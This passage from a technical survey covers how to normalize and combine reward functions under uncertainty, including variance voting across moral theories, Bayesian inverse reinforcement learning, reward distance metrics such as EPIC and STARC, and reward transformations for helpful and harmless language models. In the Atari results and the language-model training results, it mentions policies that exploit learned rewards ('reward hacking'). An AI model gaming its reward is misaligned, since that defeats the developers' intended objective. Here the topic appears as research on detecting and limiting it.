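Credences multiply the votes, not the budgets, because scaling the budgets would let a theory gain votes by being split into variants. Suppose each theory's vote is the square root of its budget. Budgets of 0.4 for deontology and 0.6 for utilitarianism then give votes of 0.63 and 0.77, so utilitarianism wins. Splitting deontology into two variants that agree about the case gives each a budget of 0.2 and a vote of 0.45, and together they win with 0.89. The same problem would arise in ensembles with near-duplicate members.

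Variance voting follows from Nash voting under some restrictions. Suppose every vote must have the form (Q − β)/α, so that it represents the theory's real preferences, and uses an amount of the budget equal to its square. The constant β doesn't affect which action wins, so the voter sets it to the mean, which uses the least budget. The voter then lowers α, which enlarges its votes, until they use up the budget. If the sequence of states is fixed in advance, equal budgets lead to equal average variances. This result depends on squaring the votes, however. In their main experiments, Ecoffet and Lehman deducted the absolute size of each vote instead because training was more stable that way. Setting β to the median would then use the least budget, and the same argument would equalize median deviation.

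### Stakes and compromise

The experiments use small grid versions of the trolley problem. In the classic version, a trolley will hit X people unless the agent reaches a switch and diverts it toward one bystander. Under utilitarianism, switching scores −1 and doing nothing scores −X. Under deontology, only harm the agent causes counts, so switching scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0. Training varied both X, from 1 to 10, and the credences in the theories, so that one agent could act on any credences without retraining.

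Intuitively, a larger X should lower the credence in utilitarianism that the agent needs before it switches. With a single trolley problem, X made no difference under Nash voting. Each voter spent its whole budget on its preferred action, so the theory with the higher credence always won. When an episode contained two trolley problems and the second X was unknown in advance, voters saved some of their budget if the first problem had low stakes, and the agent became somewhat sensitive to X. Variance voting was sensitive to X even with a single problem.

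This success comes from averaging the variance over many episodes. In a single choice between two actions, variance normalization amounts to a vote weighted by credence, so the theory with the higher credence wins, as in Nash voting. But Ecoffet and Lehman estimated one variance per theory for each setting of the credences, across all values of X. If the agent chose only between switching and doing nothing, this average would give utilitarianism a standard deviation of 2.6 and deontology one of 0.5. The agent would then switch at a utilitarian credence above 84 percent for X = 2, 57 percent for X = 5 and 37 percent for X = 10.

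The double trolley problem tests compromise.

| Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push the large man | −1 | −4 |
| Switch, hitting 2 people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing, hitting X people | −X | 0 |

Neither theory ranks switching first, but it is a reasonable compromise when the credences are similar. The variance agent switched over a range of similar credences, while the Nash agent, apart from minor artifacts, only pushed or did nothing. In a one-step version with X = 5, both theories happen to have a standard deviation of 1.7, and switching wins whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between 25 and 75 percent.

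Tactical voting explains part of the Nash agent's failure. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained the voters without information about which theory they faced, the agent sometimes compromised. These results are qualitative because each variant had only one training run, and when training was unstable, they chose by eye the plot that best represented the equilibrium. Training was unstable much more often with Nash voting than with variance voting.

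### The doomsday option

Variance voting fails in another environment, where the agent can also trigger a "doomsday" event that harms many people. Both theories rank this option last by a wide margin, and the agent never takes it. Yet its presence makes the agent do nothing in many cases where it would otherwise switch.

A one-step version with X = 5 shows how.

| | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
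| Switch | −1 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 |
| Doomsday | −300 | −10 |
| SD without doomsday | 2 | 0.5 |
| SD with doomsday | 140 | 4.5 |
| Gap between switching and doing nothing, without doomsday | 2 SDs | 2 SDs |
| The same gap, with doomsday | 0.029 SDs | 0.22 SDs |

Without doomsday, the two gaps are equal, so the agent switches if its credence in utilitarianism, C, is above 0.5. With doomsday, it switches only if C × 0.029 exceeds (1 − C) × 0.22, which requires a credence of about 0.89. Averaging the variance over all values of X from 1 to 10 does not help, since the threshold for X = 5 then rises from 0.57 to 0.89.

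The doomsday option multiplies the utilitarian standard deviation by 70 and the deontological one by only 9. If the deontological score for doomsday were −75 instead of −10, both standard deviations would grow about 70-fold and the threshold would stay at 0.5. A theory therefore loses influence over ordinary decisions if its score for a catastrophe is worse, relative to its usual stakes, than the other theories' scores are. That seems perverse, since the agent was never going to cause the catastrophe.

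Range normalization and median deviation do no better, since both put the new threshold at 0.88. Gonczarowski and Segev's rule, which measures the range over only the undominated options, would keep it at 0.5. Ecoffet and Lehman consider removing dominated options but point out that a third theory favoring doomsday would bring that option back, even if the theory had a tiny credence. They also suggest counting only the actions that the current policy takes, but leave this for later work.

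Giving rare options less weight helps only if the weight is very small. In the one-step example, if doomsday gets a thousandth of the total weight and the other two options share the rest, the threshold is still 0.80. With a weight of one in 100,000, the threshold falls to 0.52.

### Irrelevant alternatives and Arrow's theorem

The doomsday agent violates a principle called independence of irrelevant alternatives. If an agent chooses A rather than B, making a further action available should not lead it to choose B. Another principle, the Pareto principle, forbids choosing B when every theory ranks A higher. Arrow's theorem, as Ecoffet and Lehman apply it, implies that a deterministic voting system can satisfy both principles only if a single theory determines every choice. Variance voting satisfies the Pareto principle, because an action that every theory ranks higher also has the higher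 weighted sum. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, but have not proved, that Nash voting satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and violates the Pareto principle.

Choosing which theory to follow by lottery, with each theory's credence as its chance of winning, has two problems. The agent never compromises between theories, and a theory with 0.1 percent credence that favors a disaster would have a 63 percent chance of winning at least one of a thousand lotteries.

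The theorem applies only when the theories share no unit. If somebody fixes the units before looking at the available actions, a weighted sum satisfies both principles without a dictator, and adding the doomsday option changes nothing. Arrow's theorem is therefore a weaker defense of variance voting than it may seem. It shows that any method that takes its units from the options must have some drawback, but not that an option nobody wants must move a threshold from 0.5 to 0.89.

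### Units that change with the policy

The average in the variance formula covers the states the agent visits, so changing the policy can change the units. Ecoffet and Lehman give an example where Variance-SARSA can never settle on a policy. Two theories with equal credence prefer different first actions, and each gains 100 points if its preferred action is taken. If the agent takes the action theory 2 prefers, it reaches a state where theory 2's Q-values are 20 apart and theory 1's are 4 apart. Theory 1 then has the lower average variance (1,252 against 1,300), so its votes count for slightly more and the agent switches to the action theory 1 prefers. That action leads to a mirror-image state where theory 2 has the lower variance, so the agent switches back.

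This resembles the cycling that can occur when a developer rescales rewards separately within each prompt. A policy that chose each action half the time would be stable, and Ecoffet and Lehman outline a variant, Variance-PG, that might find it. In their trolley experiments, the variances settled. When the variances are constant, the method is equivalent to training one agent on a weighted sum of the theories' choice-worthiness, so holding the variances constant would also prevent the cycle.

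### Later work on morally uncertain agents

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, object to the credence-weighted sum itself because a theory with little credence can dominate it, a problem they call fanaticism. Their example is a firefighting robot with 99 percent credence in utilitarianism, which scores two rooms at −1 and −2, and 1 percent in a deontological theory, which scores them at −10,000 and −1,000. The weighted sums are about −101 and −12, so the robot enters the second room. They propose ranking actions by a weighted median or by a mean that leaves out extreme scores, and prove that the median is not fanatical at all.

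Variance normalization would also send this robot to the first room, since it reduces to a vote when there are only two options. But Szabo and colleagues argue that such differences in magnitude can't simply be normalized away. They assume that all theories already share a zero and a unit, so the large numbers reflect real differences in stakes. Without that assumption, moving one theory's zero can change which option the median picks, just as it can in reward model ensembles.

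In *Accounting for Context* (2025), Szabo and Modgil let the credences depend on the circumstances. A robot with little computing power may predict consequences badly, so it should rely less on theories that need such predictions. Their method multiplies each credence by a reliability between 0 and 1, separately for each action, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

In one example, a robot in a burning hospital can save either a stock of insulin in the left room or a patient in the right one. Act utilitarianism judges each action by its consequences, while two-level utilitarianism normally follows rules and calculates consequences only where no rule applies. The robot's calculations have a reliability of 0.1, but two-level utilitarianism has a reliable rule for saving the patient.

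| | Credence, left | Score, left | Credence, right | Score, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted sum | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories prefer the left room by 1 point, yet the robot goes right, which violates the Pareto principle. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods can violate it. They accept the violation as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within separate groups reverses in the combined data. They illustrate the paradox with admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where women had the higher admission rate in four of the six largest departments but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that admitted few people.

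Admission rates mean the same thing in every department, so the comparison with Berkeley is convincing only if the theories share a zero. In the robot's case, subtracting 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's scores preserves its preferences but changes the sums to 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, so the paradox disappears. The constant doesn't cancel as it normally would in a weighted sum, because the weights differ between actions. Subtracting each theory's mean first, as the variance voting formula does, would guarantee that the robot respects unanimity whenever there are only two options.

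*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) avoids adding theories together. It ranks them, with ties allowed, instead of giving them credences. Its planner counts an outcome as regrettable if another action would have avoided violating a theory and had a lower chance of violating it from the start. It then looks for the plan with the smallest probability of a regrettable outcome. The planner makes each comparison within one theory, so it needs no exchange rate between theories.

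A strict ranking can't change with the situation, a problem Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) point out in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* for another method that puts values in a fixed order. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a dinner appointment, but in other situations a promise may matter more than someone's welfare. They also argue that a single moral reward function can represent only one kind of moral reason. Variance voting handles both problems fairly well because it keeps a separate function for each theory, and the theory with more at stake in a given state can prevail there.

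### What has been tried on language models

Several researchers have trained language models on moral theories without having to weigh the theories against each other. An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model on one moral framework at a time, and tested whether it applied the framework to dilemmas it had not seen. The utilitarian and deontological versions both did so to some extent. *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (2024) trains a separate language model for each of several values, such as care and fairness, with a classifier's score between 0 and 1 as the reward. It then combines the models' answers, so the rewards are never added together.

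The closest test of variance normalization comes from *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023), by Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki. They fine-tuned three copies of DeBERTa, a language model that classifies text, on data meant to represent utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. They divided each copy's scores by their standard deviation and added the results, giving each theory equal credence. On a test of commonsense moral judgments, the combination was right 82.3 percent of the time, compared with 71.5 to 77.1 percent for the single models.

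This is weak evidence for using variance as a unit. Takeshita and colleagues computed the standard deviation over only the options at hand, because a representative set of actions is hard to choose. With two options, the method is therefore a majority vote. Three voters with these accuracies and independent errors would be right about 84 percent of the time by majority, so ordinary voting could account for the whole gain. The experiment also involved no reinforcement learning, so no policy could exploit the scores or shift the units.

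Nobody seems to have published a test of the full method, in which variance voting combines several moral theories to train a language model by reinforcement learning. If the model answers each prompt only once, the Q-value of a response is its reward, and the formula reduces to the average variance within prompts. An agent that takes many steps would need Q-values that include later rewards. In either case, a developer can't list every possible response and would have to estimate the variance from samples. A catastrophic response that the model never writes would then not affect the units, whereas in the trolley experiments every available action counted equally, however rarely the agent took it.

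## Posterior samples in inverse reinforcement learning

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), each posterior sample is a guess at the same reward function, the one an expert was pursuing, whereas the moral theories in the previous section differ about what matters. An agent that plans with many samples still has to add or compare their rewards, which the expert's behavior only partly determines.

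### What the expert's choices reveal

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert chooses action a in state s with a probability proportional to

exp(α × Q*(s,a,R))

Q* is the expected total reward under R from taking the action and then acting optimally, and α measures the expert's reliability. Researchers call such an expert Boltzmann-rational. Only the product of α and R affects the expert's choices. If the expert picks one of two actions 90 percent of the time, the gap in Q* between them is about 2.2 when α is 1 and 0.22 when α is 10.

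If α is known, the expert's choices fix the reward's unit. Skalse and colleagues prove that the choice probabilities then determine the reward except for two kinds of change. One is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to a step's reward. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. For example, an action that leads to either of two states with equal probability may give a reward of 1 in both cases, or 0 in one and 2 in the other. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same result.

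Researchers choose α themselves, and the experiments described below use values of 1, 10 and 50. The prior also affects the unit. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior between −Rmax and Rmax for each state's reward, or a bell-shaped or sharply peaked prior if most states probably have rewards near zero. These priors limit how large the samples can get but don't make them equally large.

Ramachandran and Amir's proof that their sampler works quickly requires Rmax to shrink in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of states. Shrinking the rewards without raising α changes the posterior, though they consider it harmless because multiplying the average reward by a constant afterwards doesn't change the optimal policy. With 1,000 states, an Rmax of 0.001, a discount factor of 0.9 and an α of 1, Q* always lies between −0.01 and 0.01, so the best action is at most 2 percent more likely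 than the worst. The model therefore predicts nearly random behavior, and the demonstrations provide little evidence for one reward over another.

### Shaping and the variance of single steps

Potential shaping lowers the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so it can't be inferred from the expert's choices. But it changes the rewards of individual steps, and therefore their variance.

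Suppose an agent starts at a fork and reaches the exit in two steps, by a left or a right path, with no discounting. Sample 1 has a posterior probability of 60 percent and gives a reward of 1 at the end of the left path. Sample 2 has a probability of 40 percent and gives a reward of 1 at the end of the right path. The table also shows a version of sample 1 shaped with a potential Φ, which is 2 halfway along both paths and 0 at the fork and the exit. The SD is the standard deviation of the rewards over the four steps.

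| Reward | Left path, steps 1 and 2 | Right path, steps 1 and 2 | Total, left and right | SD of steps | Left's lead in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
| Sample 1, shaped | 2, −1 | 2, −2 | 1, 0 | 1.79 | 0.56 |
| Sample 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.43 | −2.31 |

If the agent standardizes the per-step rewards and weights them by probability, it goes left with the original sample 1, by a margin of 0.6 × 2.31 − 0.4 × 2.31 = 0.46. With the shaped version, it goes right by a margin of 0.59. The original has about four times the influence of the shaped version, even though the demonstrations can't distinguish the two.

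Standardizing the totals would avoid the problem here, because both versions of sample 1 give 1 and 0. This works only if every episode starts in the same state. Shaping subtracts the starting state's Φ from the total, so if the starting states vary, the potentials add their own variance. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, tested a distance between rewards based on the correlation of their totals. On a task with random starting states, the distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

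### Fixing the length of the weights

Many IRL methods write the reward as a weighted sum of features, so a sample is a list of weights. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) did this for Atari games in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. They trained a network to describe each moment of a game by 64 features and sampled the weights given a ranking of 12 demonstrations. Their method, Bayesian REX, applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the total rewards of two demonstrations. It doesn't solve the game again for each sample, so a laptop can draw 100,000 samples in about five minutes. The method divides each weight vector by its L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), so every vector has length 1. Ramachandran and Amir's original method doesn't constrain the length.

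The usual justification for the constraint is that rescaling a reward doesn't change its optimal policy. But Bayesian REX applies the constraint during sampling, when the size of the reward also determines how consistent the choices should be. Suppose there is only one feature, α is 1, and someone picks option A over option B in 52 of 100 choices. Without a constraint and with a flat prior, the estimated reward gap is about 0.08, and the probability that A is better is about 66 percent. If the gap has to be either 1 or −1, the data make 1 about 55 times (e^4) as likely as −1, so the probability that A is better rises to 98 percent, with a gap of 1 instead of 0.08. With 64 features, the effect is probably milder, because a weight vector can put some of its length on features that the demonstrations don't test.

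Equal lengths also don't give the samples equal influence. The total reward of a policy is the weighted sum of its feature totals. If Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances of those totals over some set of policies, then

variance of total reward = wᵀΣw

Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Weights of (0.71, 0.71) give total rewards an SD of 1.38, while weights of (0.71, −0.71) give an SD of 0.32. Both weight vectors have length 1, but the first counts for more than four times as much when the two rewards are averaged. Measuring a feature in centimeters instead of meters would also change which vectors have length 1. A developer could avoid both problems by requiring wᵀΣw = 1, which is variance normalization over the chosen policies.

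### Planning on the average reward

Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for the posterior's mean reward also minimizes the expected loss, meaning the shortfall in value from the best policy for the true reward. This holds because a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards in each state, so its average value over all samples equals its value under the mean reward.

The theorem adds up losses measured in each sample's own units, so it assumes those units are the same. At the fork, the mean reward favors the left path by 0.6 to 0.4. Doubling the rewards in sample 2 makes it favor the right path by 0.8 to 0.6. If α is known, a sample with larger rewards represents the hypothesis that the expert chose more consistently, and the posterior already accounts for how well the data support that hypothesis. If α is a guess, the relative scales of the samples partly reflect that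 guess.

In the Atari experiments, policies trained on Bayesian REX's mean reward beat the best demonstration in all five games. In Breakout, they scored 391 on average, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. The mean-reward policies also beat policies trained on the single most probable reward in three of the five games.

But a policy can also get a high mean by exploiting the learned reward. The table shows several policies' ratings under the posterior. "No action" does nothing for the entire game, and "most probable" was trained on the single most probable reward. The last two rows show the ratings after the researchers added one ranked game from each of these two policies.

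| Game and policy | Mean | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, best of four ordinary policies | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, no action | 102.5 | −1,557 | 0 |
| Breakout, best of four ordinary policies | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout, no action | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout, most probable | 98.2 | −370 | 401 |
| Breakout, no action, after two more rankings | −5.0 | −13.5 | 0 |
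| Breakout, most probable, after two more rankings | 606.8 | 289.1 | 401 |

In Beam Rider, a policy that does nothing ranks first by the mean but last, by a wide margin, by the 5th percentile. In Breakout, the 5th percentile penalizes the best policy, which hits bricks that no demonstrator had reached. Brown and colleagues suggest using these percentiles to detect reward hacking, but a low percentile can also mean that a policy improves on the demonstrations, as in Breakout. Two further rankings were enough to tell these cases apart.

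Doing nothing has a high mean in Beam Rider because the idle game lasts so long. It runs for 99,994 steps, against about 2,965 for the ordinary policy, and the idle policy's reward per step is only a nineteenth of the ordinary policy's. If the reward were 0.0011 lower at every step, the idle policy's mean would fall to −7.5 and the ordinary policy's only to 54.3. When episodes differ in length, the choice of zero for the per-step reward affects even comparisons of means, and fixing the length of the weight vector does not prevent this.

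### Comparing with the demonstrator

A risk-averse planner gives extra weight to the samples on which its policy does badly. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, proposed a method called BROIL, which lets the user choose how much. It maximizes

λ × average of ψ + (1 − λ) × CVaR of ψ

Here ψ is a policy's performance under a sample, and CVaR (conditional value at risk) is the average of ψ over the worst samples, such as the worst 5 percent. The planner uses only the mean when λ = 1 and only the CVaR when λ = 0. ψ can be the policy's total reward, or that total minus the demonstrator's under the same sample. Subtracting the demonstrator's total gives all samples a common zero, as the reference points do in Inverse Reward Design, but it doesn't change which policy is chosen when λ = 1.

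In the first case study, a factory decides whether to replace the parts of an aging machine. The researchers drew 2,000 samples from a prior over the costs, which included a small chance of very high costs for neglecting an old machine. When λ was 1, the planner never replaced anything. When λ was 0, it always replaced parts in the oldest of four stages and sometimes in the two before it. The samples all used the same unit of cost, so the planner could compare them directly.

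In the second study, the samples came from a demonstration. An agent crossed a grid of white and red cells, and the demonstrator's path was evidence that red cells were worse, but not of how much worse. The sampler fixed the L2 norm of the weights at 1 and α at 10, and the researchers report that other values of α gave very similar results. With λ = 0, the version that used total reward took a shortcut through a red cell, while the version that subtracted the demonstrator's total avoided red cells.

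A simplified example shows how the two versions can disagree. The agent starts where it cannot copy the demonstration and can choose between a shortcut over three red cells and a detour over eight white ones. The demonstrator crossed four white cells. In sample 1, the reward is −0.71 per cell for both colors, and in sample 2, it is −1 for red and 0 for white.

| | Shortcut | Detour | Demonstration |
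|---|---|---|---|
| Total in sample 1 | −2.1 | −5.7 | −2.8 |
| Total in sample 2 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst total | −3 | −5.7 | |
| Worst total minus demonstrator's | −3 | −2.8 | |

The planner takes the shortcut if it compares the routes by their worst totals, but the detour if it compares them with the demonstration. The second result depends on the norm used to scale the samples. If the developer instead scales each sample so that its largest weight is 1, both colors carry a penalty of 1 in sample 1. In their worst cases, the detour is then 4 points worse than the demonstration and the shortcut is 3 points worse, so the planner takes the shortcut under this comparison too.

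Subtracting the demonstrator's total reward gives the samples a common zero, but their units can still differ. Regret, the shortfall from the best policy under each sample, has the same limitation because doubling a sample's rewards doubles its regrets. Dividing each sample's regrets by the difference in total reward between its best and worst policies would remove the unit, and is equivalent to range normalization.

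Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with two other methods: an older one that plans for the worst possible reward, and one that ignores risk. The version of BROIL that is scored relative to the demonstrator did better than both, on average and in the bad cases. They measured this on the posterior samples, so the comparison uses the same norm as the planning. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends BROIL's objective to continuous environments whose dynamics the agent doesn't know.

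### Removing the shaping first

Another remedy is to convert every reward to a standard form that cancels the shaping, and only then set the unit. Gleave and colleagues use such a form in a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). The standard form of R is

R(s,a,s') + average of [γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')]

The average is over a random action A and two random states S and S'. Raising Φ(s') makes entering s' more rewarding and leaving it less rewarding. The first term in the brackets makes these effects cancel, the second does the same for Φ(s), and the third removes any constant.

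EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the standard forms of two rewards and turns it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.22, and a correlation of −1 gives 1. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that you get the same number if you divide each standard form by its L2 norm and take half the L2 distance between the results. The standard forms average zero over the chosen distribution, so their L2 norm is their standard deviation, and EPIC therefore includes a variance normalization.

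Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the regret from optimizing reward B when reward A is the true one:

regret ≤ 16 × K × (L2 norm of A) × distance / (1 − γ)

K is large enough that neither reward's optimal policy makes any transition more than K times as often as it appears in the data used to compute the distance. The bound can be very loose. With K = 10, a norm of 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a distance of 0.01, the bound on regret is 160, even though regret can never exceed 200 when rewards are between −1 and 1. The bound includes the norm of A because regret is measured in A's unit, which the distance ignores.

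The distance was a better guide in experiments. Gleave and colleagues compared learned rewards with the true one in a maze, using data from a random policy, an expert and a mixture of both. They then trained policies on the rewards, and a policy trained on the true reward scored −5.2.

| Reward | Distance, random data | Distance, expert data | Distance, mixed data | True score of trained policy |
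|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| IRL, reward by state | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| IRL, reward by state and action | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

The researchers designed the Mirage reward to make the method fail. It matches the true reward except near one remote state, where it is higher than at the goal. Neither the random policy nor the expert goes there often enough to reveal the difference. An SD computed on such data would fail in the same way, because it would give Mirage almost the same unit as the true reward, however large the reward near that state was.

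Researchers have since used the distance in training as well as in evaluation. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) adds it to the training loss to control how far apart the rewards for different objectives are.

### Using the environment's transitions

EPIC ignores which transitions are possible, so that its results also apply to environments with different dynamics. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC therefore evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike any in their training data, where the rewards are inaccurate. It proposes a distance that uses the environment's own transitions instead.

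In the fork example, one can write the shaped version of sample 1 as a reward for each state, with 2 at the fork, −1 on the left path, −2 on the right path and 0 at the exit. The original gives 1 on the left path and 0 elsewhere. The two rewards rank all policies identically at this fork, but EPIC puts them 0.80 apart if it gives equal weight to every pair of states, including transitions the agent cannot make. This difference is relevant if the agent might later be able to wait at the fork, because the shaped reward would then give it 2 points per step for waiting. It is irrelevant if the environment is fixed.

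STARC (standardized reward comparison) is a family of distances for a fixed environment. Its standard form must cancel both potential shaping and the shifting of reward between an action's outcomes. One such form is

average over next states S' of [R(s,a,S') − V(s) + γV(S')]

where V(s) is the expected total reward from state s under some reference policy. This equals the action's Q-value minus V(s), or its advantage under the reference policy. If the reference policy picks a path at random, both versions of sample 1 give the left path 0.5 and the right path −0.5, so any rescaling treats them alike. (The formal definition requires some discounting, which changes the example only slightly.) Ecoffet and Lehman's variance voting also subtracts a state's mean from its Q-values before rescaling them.

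A STARC distance then divides the standard form by a norm. Skalse and colleagues allow any norm, including the gap between the best and worst policies' total reward. Dividing by that gap is a range normalization. They prove that every STARC distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret. The upper bound applies to all pairs of policies, while EPIC's upper bound applies only to optimal policies. Under their definition of regret, EPIC gives neither bound. They also show that any other distance with both bounds equals theirs up to constant factors. In their experiments, STARC distances tracked worst-case regret more closely than either earlier distance.

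This theory gives no reason to prefer range or variance, because it holds for both with different constants. The constants can be large. With 200 equally weighted policies, the range is 2 SDs if half score high and half low, but 20 SDs if one scores high, one scores low and the rest score halfway between. Switching from range to variance would change the relative weight of two samples with these score distributions by a factor of ten.

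Both groups designed these steps for comparing rewards, not for averaging them. Removing the shaping is still harmless when averaging, because it changes every policy's expected total by the same amount. Dividing by a norm, however, can discard information from the data. If α is known, a sample with small differences between actions represents the hypothesis that the expert had only weak preferences, and scaling it up to the same norm as the other samples removes that distinction. Dividing makes more sense when α is unknown or the expert always takes the best action, because a sample's scale then carries little information about the expert.

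### Asking the designer more questions

The choice of unit matters less when the samples agree, and more data can bring them closer together. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) extends Inverse Reward Design, which infers the true reward from one that a designer wrote for a training environment. In the extended method, the designer repeatedly picks from a small set of reward functions the one that leads to the best behavior.

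One example is a program that buys plane tickets. The designer writes a reward that makes the program choose a $7 nonstop flight, but she forgets to penalize overnight flights. A single written reward shows only which flight she considers best. The method then offers her two rewards that both ignore layovers, one of which leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, which shows that she dislikes overnight flights. If the two flights are otherwise alike, avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her.

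As in IRL, the likelihood assumes that the designer picks a reward with probability proportional to exp(β × true value of the resulting behavior), so the answers determine only the product of β and the true reward. Mindermann and colleagues measured regret in new environments when the agent planned on the posterior mean. Asking the designer to choose from small, random sets of rewards led to lower regret than the original method after as few as five questions, and choosing more informative sets lowered it further. Their simulated designers answered according to the likelihood that the method assumes. With real designers, whose reliability is unknown, the scale of the sampled rewards would be less certain.

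*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) spreads the questions over successive batches of environments, so the agent can learn about features missing from the first batches. Until it has learned about them, the agent plans cautiously, using either the lowest sampled reward in each state or the mean minus a coefficient times the variance. As with reward model ensembles, the right coefficient depends on the unit of reward. As the questions narrow the posterior, the variance shrinks and both rules approach planning on the mean, until a new batch introduces a feature whose reward varies across the samples.

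## Transformations, thresholds and ranks

Adding rewards lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another at a fixed rate, no matter how a developer centers and rescales them. If 1 extra point of helpfulness offsets the loss of 1 point of safety, 10 extra points offset the loss of 10. Some methods avoid this by applying a nonlinear function to each reward before adding it, or by using one reward to decide whether another counts. Others keep only the order of the scores.

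### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace each reward with

transformed reward = log(sigmoid(r(x,y) − r(x,y0)))

and add the results. Here y0 is a comparison response that counts as good enough.

The formula follows from a definition of "good". Wang and colleagues call a response good if an annotator would prefer it to y0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of that is sigmoid(r(x,y) − r(x,y0)). They want the trained policy to write each response with a probability proportional to

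reference(y given x) × p(good)^(1/beta)

When beta is 1, this is the distribution of the original model's responses, given that the response is good. The optimal policy under a KL penalty has exp(reward/beta) in place of p(good)^(1/beta), so the two match if the reward is log p(good).

Suppose a response has to be good by several criteria. If the judgments on different criteria are independent for a given prompt and response, the probability that the response is good by all of them is the product of the separate probabilities. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the sum of the transformed rewards is the log-probability that the response is good by every criterion.

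The table compares two responses whose scores are counted from y0.

| Response | Helpfulness, safety | Plain sum | Probability of good on each | Probability of good on both | Transformed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 2, 2 | 4 | 88%, 88% | 78% | −0.25 |
| Lopsided | 6, −1 | 5 | 99.8%, 27% | 27% | −1.32 |

If the two responses start out equally likely and beta is 1, training on the plain sum makes the lopsided response 2.7 times as likely as the balanced one, while training on the transformed sum makes the balanced response 2.9 times as likely as the lopsided one.

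The transformation shrinks gains above the comparison response, y0. An extra point of raw reward adds almost a full point to the transformed reward far below y0, half a point at y0, and about 0.12 points at 2 points above it. Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats y0 99 percent of the time with one that beats it 99.9 percent of the time. The raw reward makes the second ten times as likely as the first, while the transformed reward makes it 1.01 times as likely. People would hardly notice the difference between the two responses, and a learned model probably can't detect it.

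Subtracting the score of the reference response y0 removes the arbitrary constant on each prompt, but the unit still depends on how consistent the annotators were. The trade-off between rewards also still has to be chosen, and Wang and colleagues set it through y0 instead of weights. Choosing a weaker y0 for helpfulness makes that reward flatten out sooner, and training then concentrates on safety.

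The independence assumption is false for an ensemble whose members estimate the same thing. If five helpfulness models each give a response an 80 percent chance of being good, the sum corresponds to a 33 percent chance. The method suits rewards that measure different qualities.

### Results for helpful and harmless models

Wang and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with a small PaLM 2 policy and reward models of 220 million parameters. For harmlessness, y0 was a variation of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they set the threshold at a high percentile of the original model's scores on the prompt.

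A response counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the original model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum won more often than the best weighted sum of raw rewards at every KL divergence tested. It also won under best-of-n and at low KL, where there is little reward hacking, so some of the gain must come from favoring balanced responses. At high KL, the raw sum's win rate declined. The test somewhat favors the transformed sum, which is designed to produce responses that exceed a threshold on both qualities.

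In training for helpfulness alone, neither part of the transformation helped by itself. Centering made no difference, as the theory predicts for a single reward, and log-sigmoid with a fixed zero did worse than the raw reward.

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrowed a similar curve from economics. The reward grows only logarithmically above a threshold, and each lost point counts double below it. They transformed only the harmlessness reward of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. An automated judge preferred the resulting model to one trained on the plain sum of rewards in 75 percent of comparisons for harmlessness and 52 percent for helpfulness, excluding ties. They did not tune the weights of the plain sum, so a heavier weight on harmlessness might have achieved part of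 the improvement.

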